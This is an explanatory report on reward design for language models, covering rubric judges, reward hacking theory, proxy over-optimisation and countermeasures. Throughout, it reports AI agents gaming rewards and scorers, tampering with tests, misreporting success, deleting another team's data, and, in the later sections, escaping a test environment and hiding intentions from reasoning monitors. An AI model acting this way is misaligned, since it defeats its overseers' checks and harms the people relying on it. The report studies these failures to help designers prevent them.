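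For training, comparing every pair would take too long, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the rest with it. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons instead of 120. Jia and colleagues trained the same model with three different rewards and averaged its scores on five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 68.4 |
| Rubric applied to each answer separately | 69.4 |
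| Rubric written for each pair | 71.3 |

One benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain over the conventional reward model, and the score on another benchmark fell by a point. The judge also needed a lot of computing power, running on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the time in a five-day training run.

### How far to trust the judge

All these methods depend on the judge's marks. Three studies compared judges' marks with people's marks on each criterion. *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers software specifications, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers written reasoning, and *LexRubric* (2026) covers legal tasks. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

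| Study | Judge agrees with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| *LexRubric* | 79.4% | 0.59 |

In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of criteria, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often. A majority vote of nine judgements raised the judge's agreement only slightly, to 92.4% with one reviewer and 89.7% with the other.

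Judges do worse on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges' scores with people's scores for answers to cultural questions. For task quality, which people can check, the correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between one person and another. For two subjective qualities, it was 58% and 66% as high.

Agreement between model judges is not good evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not more with people. A developer who rewrites a criterion should therefore test the new version against human labels.

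#### Wording

A judge may respond more to the wording of a criterion than to the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier that predicted a judge's marks better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. This could be because some criteria are harder to meet, so they also gave the judge pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge's marks correctly reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the marks changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

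The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. These figures probably don't describe current leading models, but they are a warning for developers who choose a small judge to save money.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model judge can agree with people on average and still score individual answers differently when the instructions are reworded. The benchmark gives judges 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), scores also shifted when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the criteria, especially for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. Converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification reduced the shifts.

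#### Length and self-preference

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a weighted sum made medical answers four times as long, although length wasn't the main cause of the harm. A strong judge that compares answers directly can often avoid favoring the longer one. On RM-Bench, where the better answer may be shorter or less formatted, Jia and colleagues' system chose correctly 93.0% of the time.

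Judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. For programming tasks, where tests gave the true result, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. But its marks were 97% accurate overall, so this was a 20-fold increase on a small error rate.

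On HealthBench, self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The bias was larger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A developer can avoid the most obvious case by not using a model to judge its own answers or those of closely related models.

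#### What a wrong mark costs

The effect of a wrong mark depends on how the marks combine. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a criterion 10% of the time when the answer meets it. In a weighted sum, each mistake removes only that criterion's share of the reward. If the criterion is a gate, the mistake reduces the whole reward to zero for 10% of good answers. If a group counts only when all four of its criteria pass, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect answer gets credit for the group only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. ProRubric avoids multiplying errors by asking for one verdict per group, although each verdict is then harder to reach. Gates therefore make the most sense for criteria that a program can check or that the judge marks very reliably.

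### Who should write the criteria

Experts know which omissions are dangerous, but their time is expensive. HealthBench contains 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation. Generated rubrics cost far less, and in Gunjal and colleagues' test they did about as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model writing them had a reference answer. Rubrics that six models wrote without references led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references. A generated rubric can also copy any error in the reference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that their generated pitfall criteria added little because predicting a model's worst mistakes takes human experience.

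Bansal and colleagues' approach may be the best choice when experts have time for only a few examples, because it produced criteria for every query from 100 graded examples. It suits tasks in which the same qualities matter each time, but would work less well for medical advice, where the essential point differs from case to case.

A fixed rubric can become outdated as the model improves and starts to make different mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the model's responses and looking for qualities or errors that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *RARE* (2026) tested evolving rubrics for writing video scripts. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs, most raters preferred the evolving-rubric script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, and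 the other nine were ties or unresolved. The raters were five computer science PhD students, so professional scriptwriters might choose differently.

Evolving rubrics require extra comparisons throughout training. They also make progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.7 this week may not mean the same as 0.7 last week. Developers can hold out a fixed set of human-marked examples and score the model on them regularly. These examples can also help show whether new criteria reflect what people want or only what the judge notices.

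### When a comparison works better than a checklist

A checklist works best when people can name the requirements in advance and missing one makes the answer wrong, as in the bicarbonate example. It also gives more information than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can work out which of two answers wins from their marks on each criterion, but can't recover the marks from the winner alone.

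For creative work, people often can't list the criteria before they see the result. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) therefore asks creative professionals to choose between two outputs and explain their choice. *UniCreative* (2026) also argues for comparison when training on creative writing, because a score such as 8 out of 10 has no clear meaning without something to compare it with. Jia and colleagues' results also favour comparison for open-ended tasks. However, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they marked each answer against criteria, so a judge that compares answers should come from a different model family from the model it judges.

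Many tasks need both programmed checks and a judge. A grant application, for example, has a word limit, required documents and a budget that must add up, but its main argument can succeed in many ways. A developer can use a program to reject drafts that break the rules, then have a judge compare the rest.

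## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect score

Reward models, rubrics, model judges and hand-written rewards all produce proxies, so a designer has to decide how far to optimise them. No limit would be needed if raising the proxy could never lower the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a proxy has this property and found that, for most kinds of training, useful proxies never do.

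### Hackable pairs of rewards

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's average return under each reward. The pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the true objective and J₂ is the proxy, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

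In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is not hackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on this proxy and lower on the true reward.

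That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, every day, and another cleans only the attic, on half of all days, chosen at random. The kitchen policy has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. The attic policy scores 0.5 on both, so it has the higher proxy return even though the owner prefers the kitchen policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

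### Why linearity forces a disagreement

The proof uses the feature-expectation identity, with a separate feature for every state and action. The feature expectations are then discounted visit counts, F(π), and the return is linear in them:

J(π) = R · F(π)

This holds for any Markov reward, however curved the reward is in the designer's own features.

If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to its probabilities can shift F in any direction the environment permits. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions in which the two returns rise fastest, each scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Now shift F slightly along g₁ − g₂. The returns change in proportion to:

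J₁: g₁ · (g₁ − g₂) = 1 − cos θ

J₂: g₂ · (g₁ − g₂) = cos θ − 1

If θ is nonzero, J₁ rises and J₂ falls, so the rewards are hackable. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The argument doesn't apply to a trivial reward, because it has no direction of increase.

The same lines show that the theorem gives little information about the size of the harm. When the angle is one degree, 1 − cos θ is 0.00015. The pair is still hackable, but this particular step barely changes either return.

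### Restricting the policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, and the proof requires only this property.

Finite sets of policies are different, including the set of all policies that never act at random. If we gradually change the true reward until it reverses the ranking of two policies, the two tie just before the reversal, and the reward at that point contradicts none of the original rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay level, so two rewards must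 rank the policies identically or in reverse unless at least one reward is trivial. Training a neural network usually adjusts probabilities continuously, so the finite result gives it little protection.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a good policy with a low proxy score is as serious a problem as a bad policy with a high one, although training is unlikely to find the good one. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has a lower true return than the policy it started from.

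### Where independent quality stops rising

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against proxy reward models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They judged the results with a fixed "gold" reward model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold model stood in for human labels, so the gold score doesn't directly measure what people would have thought of the answers.

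An imperfect proxy may not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Studies from 2026 found several of these shapes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models against reward models and checked them with two larger ones. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues) used rubrics for medicine and science. *Better Call Reward* describes a model trained on legal questions.

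| Study | Proxy reward | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rose steadily | Levelled off |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Rose to 72% | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Kept rising | Peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Rose sharply | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
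| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Rose | Still rising at the last checkpoint |
| *Better Call Reward* | Rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45 | Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% over the same steps |

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent one. If the independent judge were merely stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while the training judge's scores rose. The independent judge's errors could also have changed during training, so the researchers looked at the answers themselves, which had become more similar and formulaic.

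Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that an answer had newly passed since the previous checkpoint. In medicine, when training used the weak judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these passes early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or that were on the right topic but never made the required claim.

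*MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice. Suppose one answer earns 0.5 for real content, and another earns 0.4 for real content and 0.3 for an empty assurance. GRPO compares each score with the average, 0.6, so it discourages the better answer. Without the undeserved 0.3, the average would be 0.45 and GRPO would encourage the better answer.

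A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Wang and colleagues' result looks milder, because their independent score levelled off without falling much. They measured how much of the proxy's gain was real with:

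capture index = 1 − (gain in independent score) / (gain in proxy score)

If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the independent score by 1, the index is 0.5. At the end of training, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four combinations of model and reward model.

However, the plateau hid some serious damage. One model answered 35% of factual questions correctly before training. After training against a reward model that favoured displays of diligence, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. After training against a different reward model, models invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. An independent reward model can therefore miss failures that a direct test of facts would catch.

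### Forecasting the gain before training

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to estimate the early part of the curve in advance. They measure optimisation by KL divergence, d, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For small d:

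gain in human rating ≈ A√d + Bd

A depends on how strongly the proxy and human ratings vary together, and B on whether the highest-scoring answers are better or worse than that relationship suggests. Both are estimated from a sample of answers that several people have rated. If A is 1 and B is −1, the expected gain is 0.09 at d = 0.01 and 0.16 at d = 0.04, so quadrupling the distance less than doubles the gain.

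The forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out ratings of summaries, translations and stories, but only for d up to 0.10. Keeping the better-scoring of two answers can already give a d of ln 2 − ½ = 0.19. In a test with training, the gain was about half of what the idealised model would give at the same distance. The method can help a designer decide whether a proxy is worth using, but it can't locate the peak of a long training run.

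### What the Gray Swan figures measure

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

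Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Scores for individual models are quite uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

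The figures show that capable agents don't inevitably cheat often. They don't show which rewards the developers used, so they can't establish that one kind of reward is safer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affected cheating in its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that instructions also matter, with increasingly strict warnings cutting cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

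Rates from chosen scenarios also don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The most common way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises:

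average proxy reward − β × KL divergence

The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 5 points above the usual answer. After optimisation, the model gives the flawed answer 11% of the time if β is 2, 60% if β is 1, and 99.6% if β is 0.5. The penalty limits this increase, but a large enough error in the proxy can still outweigh it.

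Wang and colleagues credit this penalty for the plateau in their results, but their evidence is suggestive at best. One run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations of independent quality after its peak, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. However, losses across the study ranged up to 0.10. *Better Call Reward* is a clear warning against relying on distance alone, because its model's accuracy had dropped 17 percentage points when the KL divergence was only about 0.007.

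The penalty takes little compute, but it also limits real improvements and preserves the starting policy's faults. It makes most sense when the starting policy is already acceptable.

### Stopping at the peak

A designer can instead score the model regularly on something not used in training, and keep the version that does best. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, this would have meant keeping the model from around step 240. The training reward can't be relied on to show which version is best. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, it was still at or near its highest value when training ended.

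The independent judge in Yang and colleagues' study cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so it is practical to use every 20 steps but not on every answer. Human checks cost even more. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

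If a designer checks many versions and keeps the best one, some of its lead will be luck, so the designer should keep a final set of human judgements out of the selection. Early stopping can't help a run like the legal one, where the earliest version tested was the best.

### Using several scores

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score badly on another. The designer still has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose three reward models score two answers to a medical question:

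| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Confident, with an invented study | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |

Ranking the answers by average score selects the confident answer with the invented study, while ranking them by worst-case score selects the plain answer. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The confident answer's standard deviation is 3.3, so any multiple above about 0.2 is enough to select the plain answer.

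The worst-case rule would reject the better answer if the study was real and the third model gave a low score only because its training data contained no similar answers. Neither rule helps if all three models give the invented study a 9. This is a realistic danger because, as Wang and colleagues note, earlier work found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors.

Separate reward models take extra computing power to train and run. Yang and colleagues get some of the same benefit from a single rubric by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. All the answers to one prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but no particular criterion is guaranteed to be rewarded. For their largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average independent score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in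 medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

Even so, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have gained more than dropping criteria and training to the end. A designer can also combine dropping criteria with stopping early.

### Hard limits and quantilisers

A hard constraint removes an option, however high its proxy reward. Examples include withholding a password and rejecting any code that fails its security tests. Hard constraints suit dangers that people can name in advance and that a program can reliably block.

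A written instruction is much weaker than a real barrier. In Kouremetis's tests, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating even under the strictest warning, and models moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Barriers can fail too. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If a constraint depends on a measured threshold, an agent may learn to stay just inside it. Wang and colleagues found a small excess of training answers just below the level that triggered a targeted audit.

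Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the risk of disasters that nobody has specified in advance. The system takes the options a trusted starting policy might produce, ranks them by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If that policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions and q is 10%, the new rate is at most once in 1,000, however high the disaster scores on the proxy.

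A limit on KL divergence doesn't give the same protection. Choosing from the top 10% gives a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster on 32% of decisions, by putting nearly all of its change into that one option. Best-of-n sampling protects in the same way as a quantiliser. With ten samples, a disastrous answer can win only if at least one of the ten is disastrous, so the probability of a disastrous answer rises at most tenfold.

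The guarantee depends entirely on the starting policy. A rate of one in 1,000 may be unacceptable for a system that makes millions of decisions. A quantiliser also usually fails to choose the best option, even when the proxy scores that option correctly.

### Asking a person

When reward models disagree, as they do about the invented study, the system can ask a person to decide. This uses people's time where the scores are least certain, and their answers can improve the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a repair method and a proof that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward yields a true return at least as high as that of a reference policy.

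Correcting a proxy score may prevent over-optimisation only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), fresh expert feedback corrected a proxy that predicted only the expert's scores, but training over-optimised the corrected version within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant to over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

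Asking only about uncertain cases also misses errors that all the reward models share, so some checks should be random. Wang and colleagues tested audits that replaced an answer's proxy reward with the independent score and added a penalty if the proxy score was much too high. They compared rare audits with large penalties to frequent audits with small ones, keeping the average penalty the same. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the model's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. Random audits worked as well as the same number of targeted ones. A pair of reward models did the auditing, and human audits at these rates would cost far more.

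### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

Audits work only if they can detect what the designer wants to prevent. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this makes most current rewards dangerous for very capable learners. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends on what the system visibly does and not on what it is thinking. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught, because an undetected lie receives no penalty.

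Suppose a lie gains 1 point, an overseer catches 20% of lies, and the penalty for each one caught is 10 points. A learner that can't predict the checks averages 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 point per lie, so it scores better by being honest. A learner that can tell when a lie will go unnoticed gains 1 point each time it lies in those cases, however large the penalty. Byrnes expects such a learner to end up trying to avoid detection rather than to be honest. With enough ability, it might appear cooperative while waiting for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory and gather power.

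Byrnes suggests looking for rewards that depend partly on the learner's internal state. He thinks human social instincts work this way, since people can feel pride or guilt about things nobody else will ever see. He presents this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have a working design.

One objection is that a learner doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as its goal. Byrnes himself gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug even though their brains would reward them for taking it. A system that practises honesty in thousands of checked cases might likewise become honest in unchecked ones. This possibility weakens the claim that deception is inevitable, but it doesn't give a designer a way to ensure honesty.

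Another objection is that today's language models learn a great deal by imitating human text before they receive any reward. Byrnes accepts this objection and applies the argument to future language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

Developers can inspect a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so the reward depends less on visible results. But optimising against a monitor of written reasoning can teach models to hide their intentions, as it did in a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite. A reward based on a network's internal activity could create the same incentive, since it too would be a proxy for honesty.

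Some evidence suggests that cheating spreads beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This supports part of Byrnes's argument but doesn't show that the models had formed a lasting plan to deceive. Low cheating rates can't settle the question either, because an honest agent and one that recognises when it is being observed could both score 0.8%.
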